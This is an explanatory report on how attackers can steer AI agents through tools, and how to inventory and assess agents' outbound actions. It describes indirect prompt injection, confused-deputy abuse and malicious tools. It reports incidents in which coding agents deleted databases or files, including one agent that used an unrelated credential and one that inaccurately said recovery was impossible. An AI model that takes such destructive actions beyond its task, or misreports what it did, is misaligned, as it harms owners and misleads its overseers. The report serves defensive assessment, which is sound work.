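# Outbound actions of AI agents: what an attacker can make an agent do, and how to assess it

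## How an agent acts, and how someone else can steer it

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it call tools repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. A tool is a function the model may use, such as one that sends an email, and a tool call is one request by the model to run that function with given arguments, such as a recipient and a subject line. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, but inside such a program it can read a mailbox, change files, query a database, order goods or answer customers. The program around the model, called the harness, passes text to the model, runs its tool calls and enforces any rules the owner has set.

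An outbound action is anything an agent does that reaches beyond the model, including tool calls, reads, responses to people and the use of paid resources. Owners deploy agents to take these actions, which also interest attackers because an agent that can pay a supplier's invoice can also pay a fraudulent one.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how one turn works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The turn starts with a request from the user. The harness builds a prompt, a long text containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, the developer's rules, details about the working environment and, at the end, the request. The model then produces either a final answer to the user or a tool call. If it's a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times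 in a single turn, until the model produces a final answer.

Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its mailbox and its accounting software, and the owner asks it to enter the week's invoices. On the first pass, the model outputs a call to fetch unread mail. The harness runs the call with the owner's credentials and adds the messages to the prompt. On the second pass, the prompt contains the owner's request and the full text of every message, including those from strangers. The model outputs a call to record an invoice, and the harness logs in to the accounting software, records it, and returns the confirmation as more text. After a few more passes, the model reports that it has entered three invoices.

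Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, which other code carries out. Ordinary software can therefore check or refuse every tool call before anything happens, but whether it does depends on the harness and the tool. Codex, for instance, confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox that limits file and network access. Many users also add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which programs offer tools to agents. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox does not cover these tools, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

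The accounting software receives a valid login and a well-formed request. Neither shows whether the entry originated with the owner, the model or a stranger's email.

### Instructions and data in one channel

By the second pass, the prompt contains both the owner's request and the strangers' emails. A person would treat the request as an order and the emails as material to work on, but the model receives both through the same input.

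In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why prompt injection is hard to prevent in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model continues a text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. It processes an order from the owner and a sentence in an attachment in the same way. In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

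They do have partial substitutes. In Codex, each item in the prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Developers also mark which passages are data and train models to prefer instructions over anything in the data that resembles one. In David C's view, all such methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make it internally. They make attacks less likely to work but do not rule them out, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem.

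Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker talks to the agent, for example by typing instructions into a support chat to try to override the company's own. In indirect injection, the instructions are in content that the agent reads while working for somebody else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. Without accessing the recruiter's system, a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

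Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the concept of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They pointed out that once an application retrieves web pages or documents, anyone who can write to those sources can reach the model. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they built on GPT-4. Opening the Bing Chat sidebar next to a web page was enough for instructions on the page, invisible to human visitors, to affect the model. An attacker could also email such instructions to an assistant that processes incoming mail, place them in a code repository, or trick users into pasting them.

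Greshake and colleagues compared a language model processing untrusted text to a computer running untrusted code, and they identified similar harms: data theft, fraud, intrusion into connected systems, false summaries and loss of service. They also described a worm that spreads when an email assistant reads a malicious message and sends it on to others. Many of these harms were projections in early 2023, when few applications could act on their own. Agents can now act through mailboxes, terminals and payment tools. The underlying weakness remains, and Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

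### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics and stored them in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records.

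One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file and opened it. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler a new permission. A list of forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It drew some authority from the customer and some from the company, and had no way to state which it was using. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are references that identify a file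 and also carry the right to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file would then have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

The invoicing agent is in the same position as the compiler. A stranger who emails the firm cannot log in to its accounts, but the agent can, and the accounting software checks the agent's credentials just as the operating system checked the compiler's permission. If the email causes the model to emit a tool call that the stranger wants, the call runs with the owner's authority.

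In one respect, the problem is worse in an agent than in the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which file name came from the customer and which they had written in themselves. In an agent, the request, the amounts and the account numbers all pass through the model, which outputs a tool call with no dependable record of which text led to it. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises owners to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack rather than wait for a complete fix. He suggests measuring that impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

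This gives an assessor a usable starting point. They can look up what the tools permit without having to predict how clever an injection would need to be, which nobody can do. What the tools permit is an upper limit on what an attacker can make the agent do, and controls outside the model can lower it. If the harness refuses any payment above 50 euros, the attacker can make the agent pay at most 50 euros at a time.

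### Who may be behind a harmful action

Injected text is only one cause of harmful tool calls. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes five kinds of adversary: an outsider who uses the agent like any other user, a provider of content, a supply-chain attacker, an insider, and somebody who has taken over a connected service. An assessment of outbound actions can leave insiders who can rewrite the agent's instructions or read its stored passwords mostly to ordinary staff controls, but it should also cover the agent's own mistakes, which involve no adversary.

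A hostile user has legitimate access to the agent and tries to get more than they are entitled to, such as another customer's order history or an undeserved refund. An attacker who writes a web page, CV or email may have no access to the agent and may not know which agents will read the text.

Suppliers of tools are in a stronger position, because their code runs whenever the agent calls the tool and their description of it becomes part of the prompt. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET has identified a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Other software on the same machine can also steer an agent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a demonstration by Manifold Security in which an unrelated browser extension made Anthropic's browser assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.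 The assistant accepted a simulated click as a real one from the user, so the attack did not depend on deceiving the model. Manifold rated the flaw as high in severity, and as critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

A compromised service is one the owner had good reason to trust before someone else took control of it. For example, an attacker who gets into the email account an agent uses to exchange reports can send the agent instructions from a familiar address.

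Finally, an agent may take a harmful action without anyone steering it. A model can misread a request, pick the wrong customer record or invent the name of a software package. Such errors can also create an opening for an attacker. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a case from August 2026 in which researchers found unclaimed references on 120 domains in llms.txt files, which websites publish as guidance for language models. Criminals could exploit these references, and an agent that acted on outdated or hallucinated documentation could install malware.

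An assessment of outbound actions covers all five causes because a deleted customer table does the same damage whether a hostile user, a web page, a bad tool, a hijacked account or a plain mistake led to the call. Defences on the input side tend to work against only one cause. For example, a filter that screens incoming email for injected instructions does nothing about a hallucinated package name. A limit on the action itself, such as a login that cannot delete tables, works whatever the cause, provided the call goes through that login. The causes still affect how likely an attack is, since an agent that reads only the firm's own price list has far fewer potential attackers than one that reads mail from the public.

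The damage affects one or more of the three properties that security specialists try to protect in any computer system. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, and an agent breaches it by sending a client list to an outsider. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owner intended, and an agent breaches it by changing a supplier's bank details at a stranger's request. Availability means that systems and money are there when the owner needs them, and an agent breaches it by deleting files or running in a loop until the budget is gone.

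### Indirect injection in 2026: what is publicly known

Researchers have shown many times that indirect injection can work, but it is harder to establish how often real attackers use it. Most evidence was anecdotal until recently, when two large scans of the public web provided better evidence.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-facing servers. The main web sample had about eight affected pages per million. Many of the injections were defensive. Roughly 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. The largest group, about 8,900, was meant to disrupt, mostly by making a model produce rubbish. Only 13 were meant to extract data.

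The same team tested the effect of such text in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received a page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. These results are weak evidence about a determined attacker targeting a particular agent, because the trials involved summarising web pages and most of the injections were crude.

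Google reached a similar view in April 2026 after its own scan. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and notices to keep AI systems away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some to delete files, none of them sophisticated. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to increase in scale and sophistication.

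Security companies describe a more serious threat, partly because they look for the worst cases and sell protection against them. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, lists live sites designed to trigger unauthorised payments, destroy data or leak sensitive information. One page advertised a scam product and included instructions telling any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 describes the technique as actively weaponised, but it rates severity by the attacker's intent and knew of no confirmed success against an ad-checking agent in real use. Forcepoint found ten further injections aimed at fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani added that the impact grows with the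 agent's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise poses little risk.

Reports from the summer of 2026 suggest a more commercial interest in indirect prompt injection. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

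Most of this evidence concerns the open web. Google's scan left out most social media and any site behind a login, and no web archive contains private email, shared documents or support tickets. Business agents do much of their reading in those places, and an attacker can target a single company there without leaving anything for a crawler to find.

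## Listing the agent's actions and sorting them

An assessment starts with a list of the agent's tools. The assessor can copy part of it from the agent's prompt, but developers write the prompt for the model, so it may not show whose login a tool uses, what a call costs or whether anyone can reverse its effect. The assessor has to get those facts from the tool's code, the settings of the connected accounts and the people who run those accounts.

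Attackers also want a list of what an agent can do. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a US research organisation's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes an entry on adversaries finding out which tools an agent has so that they can pick the agents most worth attacking. Another entry covers finding out what triggers an agent, such as an incoming email.

### What to record for each tool

Five facts about each tool are enough to start with.

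The tool counts as reading anything that can enter the prompt through it. It helps to note who could have written that material, because that determines whether it is untrusted.

What the tool changes is anything outside the model that differs after the call, including a stranger's inbox.

For credentials, the assessor should write down everything the login permits, regardless of the tool's description. A tool for looking up customer records may use a login that can also delete them, so that only the tool's own code prevents deletion. MITRE notes that owners may give agents tools and data sources that users cannot reach directly, and that adversaries abuse the agent's access to reach them. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, and an assessor can spot it in the credentials column.

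Cost includes any fee for the call and the model's own charge for processing the result, which stays in the prompt on later passes.

The last fact is whether the owner can undo the effect, how long that takes and what they lose in the process. The owner may be able to restore a deleted file from version history within a minute, but they can't take back a sent email.

The following example is invented. A small travel firm gives its staff an office assistant with ten tools.

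| Tool | Reads | Changes or sends | Login | Cost of a call | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | All mail to the bookings address, from anyone | Marks messages as read | Bookings mailbox | Model use | Nothing to undo |
| Send mail | Nothing | Sends from the bookings address to anyone | Bookings mailbox | Model use | No |
| Read shared drive | Contracts, price lists, staff files, saved attachments | Nothing | Service account for the whole drive | Model use | Nothing to undo |
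| Write to shared drive | Nothing | Creates, overwrites and deletes files | Same service account | Model use, storage | Yes, for 30 days |
| Look up customer | Names, passport numbers, trips, customers' own notes | Nothing | Database login that can also write | Model use | Nothing to undo |
| Update customer | Nothing | Changes bookings and contact details | Same database login | Model use | From last night's backup, losing the day's entries |
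| Fetch web page | Any public page | Sends the requested address to the site | None | Model use, small fee | No |
| Pay by company card | Nothing | Pays any seller | Card in the firm's name | Up to 2,000 euros | Only if the seller or bank agrees |
| Run code | Any file on the office server | Anything the server account may change | Server account, plus passwords stored there | Model use, server time | Depends on the code |
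| Post in staff chat | Nothing | Posts to any channel | Assistant's own chat account | Model use | Partly: colleagues may have read it |

The inventory should also include two entries that aren't tools. The first is the assistant's answers to staff, who may act on them. The second is running the assistant itself, because every pass of the agent loop costs money even if the model makes no consequential tool calls.

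The table shows that outsiders can write text that reaches the model through four of the tools: those that read the inbox, the web, the shared drive and the customer database. The owner might have missed the last two. The shared drive holds attachments from suppliers, and the customer database has a notes field that customers fill in. The owner might also have missed that "Look up customer" uses a login that can rewrite every booking.

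### NIST's classifications by purpose and by permission

Larger agents have far more than ten tools, so an assessor needs a way to group them. In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre, CAISI, held a workshop on this with about 140 experts. The resulting note from August 2025, NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, lists seven ways to sort tools: by what they do, what they can access, how much harm they could cause, how reliable they are, the form in which the agent uses them, how easily people can observe their effects, and how much discretion the agent has in using them. The harm criterion includes whether effects can be reversed and whether they linger or compound. NIST developed two of the seven into full classifications.

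The classification by purpose has three groups. Perception tools let a model observe its environment, for example through an internal database, an internet search or a screen. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, planning aids and memory, help it work through problems. Action tools affect the environment directly. NIST divides them into logging in, operating a computer or website, running code, using other software such as a calendar, controlling physical equipment, contacting people and dealing with other agents. Four of the travel firm's tools (the inbox, the drive, the customer lookup and the web) are for perception, and the other six are for action.

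Memory fits awkwardly under reasoning, because an attacker who influences a note the agent saves also influences the work it does after rereading that note. For security purposes, an assessor should record a memory tool as one that changes something.

NIST's classification by permission sorts tools by what they may do (read only, constrained write or write) and whether the environment is trusted or untrusted. The examples in a trusted environment are retrieval from the owner's documents (read only), work through a single application's interface (constrained write) and a coding agent in a trusted repository (write). The examples in an untrusted environment are deep research (read only), browser use (constrained write) and computer use, where the agent operates a whole desktop (write).

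This separates tools that the classification by purpose groups together. Reading the inbox and reading the firm's own price list are both perception, but only the inbox is open to messages from strangers. The label "trusted" is a weak point because an environment stays trusted only as long as nobody brings in outside material, and an assistant that saves attachments to the shared drive does this every day. "Constrained write" is also broad, and could cover both a chat post and a card payment with a 2,000-euro limit. NIST suggests that users add finer levels of permission and trust.

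### What tools agents actually have

The best public evidence on how agents' tools have changed comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected MCP servers, each of which offers one or more tools, from the code-hosting site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. Stein started with 73,338 candidates and removed duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars and entries that were not really servers, which left 19,388. These offered 177,436 tools, which developers published between November 2024 and February 2026.

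The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools by NIST's three purposes. It also labelled each server as narrow-purpose, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, or general-purpose, such as one that controls a web browser. To check the purpose labels, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker on the generality labels, where six experts each labelled 100 servers and agreed with the model 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3.

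To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% for servers published by registered companies. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads included the ability to act. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Few servers could make payments, but their number grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

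Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they count installations, some of which may be developers trying something out, rather than how often agents call a tool. The counts also leave out remotely hosted servers and private copies, and Stein had to assume that someone who installs a server uses all its tools equally. So we can't conclude from the 65% that actions make up two thirds of what agents do. The direction of the change is more certain, because the shift is large and the purpose labels proved reliable. I am less confident in the nine-point rise in general-purpose tools, because experts often disagreed with that label.

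General-purpose tools still matter most to an assessor, whatever their exact share. Over the whole period they made up about 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads, so a few popular ones account for much of the use. They also raise the risk in two ways. Stein points out that an agent is more likely to meet injected instructions on the open web, and that it can act on them only if it has a tool to do so. A browser exposes the agent to the open web and also lets it act on the instructions it finds there.

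General-purpose tools are the hardest to describe. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has one clear use and one clear risk, but a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware. Stein concedes that the study's method can measure how common general-purpose tools are but cannot classify what agents do with them.

### Four categories of outbound action

Both NIST classifications cover tools, so they have no place for an agent's answers or for the bill it runs up. Sorting by the kind of harm gives four categories that do:

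- **Tool calls** that change something, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance.
- **Data access**, meaning what the agent can read and where that data can end up.
- **Responses**, which people may believe and other programs may process.
- **Resource cost**, meaning the computing and paid services that the agent uses.

Security teams often have to report their findings in terms of a published list, and four are relevant here. Two come from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used rankings of software risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, presents the December 2025 list for agents, whose entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10. It names a known incident for six of the ten. *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026) is the August 2026 edition of an older list for applications built on language models. OWASP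 ranked its entries mainly by expert vote, with a check against recorded incidents. The security vendor Invicti explains in its guide to the new edition, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), that the LLM list treats the model as a component in an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory.

ATLAS is much longer. It describes individual attack techniques and grades each by maturity. In the July 2026 version, MITRE rates exfiltration through an agent's tools as "realized", the general technique of invoking an agent's tools as "demonstrated", and running up a victim's costs as only "feasible".

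The fourth list is the seven attacker goals, G1 to G7, in the survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun. None of these lists uses the four categories above, so the placements in this table are judgement calls. Full ATLAS numbers begin with "AML."

| Category | OWASP agentic list (2025) | OWASP LLM list (2026) | ATLAS | Survey goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | ASI02 Tool Misuse; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse; ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | LLM03 Excessive Agency | T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation; T0048.000 Financial Harm | G3 Privilege escalation; G5 Fraud |
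| Data access | No separate entry; nearest are ASI01 and ASI03 | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure; LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | T0085 Data from AI Services; T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | G1 Data exfiltration |
| Responses | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | LLM07 Misinformation; LLM10 Improper Output Handling | T0048.001 Reputational Harm; T0048.003 User Harm | G2 Integrity subversion |
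| Resource cost | No separate entry; nearest is ASI02 | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | T0034 Cost Harvesting | G4 Resource abuse |
| Causes and spread, any category | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities; ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning; ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; ASI08 Cascading Failures; ASI10 Rogue Agents | LLM01 Prompt Injection; LLM04 Supply Chain; LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | T0051 LLM Prompt Injection; T0110 AI Agent Tool Poisoning | G6 Persistence; G7 Supply-chain compromise |

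The bottom row is long because many entries in these lists describe how an attack starts or spreads. An assessor who uses only the agentic list could miss whole categories of harm, because it has no entry named for stolen data or cost. EchoLeak, a case in which hidden instructions made an assistant leak data, appears there under goal hijack. The LLM list names both stolen data and cost, which is a good reason to use the two lists together.

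Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly divide an attacker's goals into outcomes, which do the damage, and enablers, which mainly give the attacker more leverage. Data exfiltration, resource abuse and fraud are outcomes, while privilege escalation, persistence and supply-chain compromise are enablers. Integrity subversion can be either. An agent's connections to outside services, such as mail, payments and cloud computing, are the only part of the agent they link to all three outcomes.

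OWASP reorders its LLM list with each edition, so the same number can refer to different risks in different documents. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption, which was LLM10 in 2025. LLM10 now means improper output handling. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the 2025 numbers, as do many assessments still in circulation, so any reference to a number needs the edition's year. For other standards, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 risks from four source lists to 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU AI Act.

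### Where the categories overlap

Many actions fall into more than one category. If the travel firm's assistant emails a client list to a stranger, it makes a tool call, discloses data and sends a message that somebody may act on. MITRE recognises this overlap in its exfiltration entry, where the leak can be an email, an edited document or an updated customer record. Paying a supplier is a tool call that also spends money. An agent that can run code can take nearly any action in the table.

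The assessor should give each tool one row in the inventory and mark every category that applies. The marked categories determine which questions to ask about the tool. For "send mail", the questions are who can receive a message, what data it could contain and what a recipient might do after reading it. Putting the tool in only one category would leave out two of these questions.

Every action uses some computing, so resource cost is worth marking only where a call has its own price or where someone else could easily trigger many calls. In the example, it applies to the card, the code tool and the web fetch. It also applies to the separate line for running the assistant itself, because anyone can send the bookings address a thousand emails.

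### How inventories go wrong

The most serious gaps come from tools that give access to a whole environment. "Run code" is one row in the travel firm's table, but no one could list everything that code might do. Suppose the office server also stores the password for the firm's accounting package. The assistant can then reach the accounts, although they don't appear in any tool's description. If the mailbox password is there too, removing the "Send mail" tool won't stop the assistant from sending mail.

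In 2026, MITRE added a note to its entry on tool invocation explaining that an agent on a phone or desktop can also open an installed application indirectly, for example through a link that the operating system passes to that application. The application may then perform an action that the owner never offered to the agent as a tool, and the usual request for confirmation may not appear.

For such tools, an assessor can list what the agent has access to instead of every action it could take: which files the account can open, which services the machine or browser is logged in to, which stored passwords it can read and which network addresses it can reach. This takes longer than copying a list of tools, but it can be completed. The owner can also use the result to reduce the agent's access, for instance by moving the accounting password to another machine.

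Some tools that seem only to read also send data. To fetch a web page, the assistant has to send the page's address to someone else's server, and the address can carry other data. NIST gives deep research, which involves fetching many pages, as an example of read-only access, and MITRE defines exfiltration through agent tools in terms of tools that can write. An assessor who relied on either description would overlook the fetch tool, so the inventory has a column headed "Changes or sends".

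Inventories also go out of date. Connecting one MCP server usually adds several tools, about nine on average in Stein's data, and the person who connects it may want only one of them. Stein counted roughly 4,900 public tools in January 2025 and 177,000 thirteen months later. Over the same period, the share of new servers that showed signs of being built with AI help rose from 6% to 62%. An agent that can write code may also build a tool when it needs one, and no list made beforehand would include it.

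A tool can change while its name stays the same. MITRE describes attackers who publish a harmless tool, wait until it has real users and a good reputation, and then release a malicious update. An inventory should therefore record each tool's version and the date it was checked. Comparing the inventory with the list of tools that the harness currently gives the model will reveal added or renamed tools, but not an update that doesn't change the tool's description.

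It also won't reveal a new permission like the one that caused the problem with Hardy's compiler. For example, an administrator at the travel firm might give the drive's service account access to the payroll folder so that another program can use it. The assistant's list of tools would not change, but "Read shared drive" would now include everyone's salary.

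## Changing files, running code and calling APIs

Suppose the travel firm's log shows that its office assistant deleted a folder of contracts from the shared drive at 14:02. The firm had approved the tool, the login was valid and the call was well formed. Three faults could explain the deletion. The assistant may have deleted the contracts during a job that didn't call for deleting anything. The job may have been to delete an old folder, but the assistant named the wrong one. Or the tool may contain bad code that removed something the assistant never named. The firm has to find out which fault occurred because each has a different remedy.

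### A permitted tool used for the wrong purpose

A login's permissions allow an action regardless of its purpose, so if they allow deletion, they also allow deletions the task doesn't require.

The best-known case involved no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted data from his live application's database. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. On 18 July, Lemkin reported in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked after all. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

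Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, NDTV reported, offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad also acknowledged problems with a "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. If a freeze is only an instruction to the model, the agent's login still lets it delete live data. Withholding the login to the live database would prevent that.

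The best-documented case of 2026 involved cloud administration. Cloud companies let customers' programs create and delete servers, storage and databases through an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that a service accepts from other software. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used one such request on 24 April 2026 to delete the entire database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. A news report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says that it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an API token, which works like a password for programs, found in a file unrelated to its task.

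Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens that cover a single project, but this token covered everything in the customer's account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately. Botcrawl reports that more than 30 hours later, PocketOS was still running on an old backup with large gaps and had no clear answer about recovery. Railway eventually restored all the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API.

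### A valid tool given harmful arguments

Sometimes the agent uses a tool the job requires but passes it the wrong folder, customer number or server.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running the model had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's documents and settings (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1671*, 2026). The agent was doing a cleanup, so deleting files was part of the job. Shumer stopped it, but only after it had done much of the damage.

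OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), drew on a handful of similar reports to explain that the model tried to change the home directory setting to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. He said this happened mostly when users had given the agent full access with no sandbox and no automatic review. Two developers had complained of irreversible losses, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI responded by steering users towards safer modes and adding safeguards. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported a patch in August.

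An argument can also look right but be wrong. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The user had told it to change only a test copy, but it misjudged where the test copy ended because of a Windows junction, a kind of link between folders.

Developers train models to avoid such errors, with some success. In scores reproduced by OwnYourAI, GPT-5-Codex got 0.66 on OpenAI's own test of avoiding destructive actions, and GPT-5.3-Codex got 0.88. The home-directory deletions happened after that improvement. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a later model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misaligned behaviour of all kinds. Despite this progress, an owner whose agent runs thousands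 of jobs with full access should still expect an occasional bad deletion.

### Why ordinary software flaws return

Harmful arguments can point a tool at the wrong target. If the tool handles its arguments carelessly, they can also make it do things its developer never intended. The kinds of flaw that allow this are decades old.

Suppose a tool saves email attachments under a name the model supplies. If it appends that name to a folder path without checking it, a crafted name can make it save the file elsewhere on the server (path traversal). A tool that inserts an argument into a shell command may run part of the argument as a separate command (command injection). A tool that fetches any URL it receives may fetch one inside the company's network that outsiders can't reach (server-side request forgery).

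Web developers learned to check anything that a visitor types into a form. The values that a model passes to a tool need the same check, because the model may have copied them from a stranger's email. Developers can easily leave it out, because the model looks like part of their own program. The usual description of a tool's arguments doesn't help much, because it may require only that a file name be text, and a malicious file name is also text.

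Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise developers to treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and to validate its output before running it. They cite a study that found 19 flaws in 11 frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. The flaws allow remote code execution, which means an outsider can run programs of their choice on the machine. The problem isn't confined to one product, but the study's count doesn't measure how often attackers have used such flaws.

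Unlike prompt injection, these flaws have dependable fixes. The tool can work out the full path and refuse anything outside its folder, or pass arguments to a program separately instead of pasting them into a command. These fixes block values that are never legitimate, but not a valid customer number that belongs to the wrong customer.

### A malicious or flawed tool

In the cases so far, the tools did what the agent's calls specified. A malicious tool can appear to the agent to work correctly while also doing something else.

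Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, point out that a tool inherits the agent's access to files, including stored memory and credentials. They list 13 things that its code might do, without claiming that the list is complete:

| Property harmed | What the tool's code may do |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Send the user's request and the agent's activity to an outsider; save them locally for later collection; send out files with the agent's memory, documents or credentials; search for stored credentials; use those credentials on other services |
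| Integrity | Add false records to the agent's memory or documents; delete local files; delete database records; download a malicious program |
| Availability | Take over the processor; take over the graphics processor; slow down the tool's responses; encrypt files |

Any tool, even a currency converter, could do all of this unless the owner runs it somewhere with less access than the agent has.

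The July 2025 compromise of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, shows how malicious code can reach users through a reputable supplier. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the build system for the assistant's Visual Studio Code editor extension had wider permissions than it should have had. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the code went into the next release automatically. The code would have started the Amazon Q agent with instructions to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources, as JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains.

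Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July and the release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July. Amazon's checks let the release through, and the company discovered the problem on 23 July, after researchers had raised the alarm. AWS found that a syntax error by the attacker had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. The company revoked the credentials, withdrew the release and issued version 1.85.0, but it could not remove copies already installed and had to ask customers to update.

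A tool can also be dangerous even if nobody has tampered with it. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that two of its coding products could run common commands for searching and displaying text without asking the user, even when a malicious file was involved. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind the Amazon Q plugins. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically. As with a tampered release, the owner's remedy for such flaws is to update or remove the tool.

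### Why shell access includes everything else

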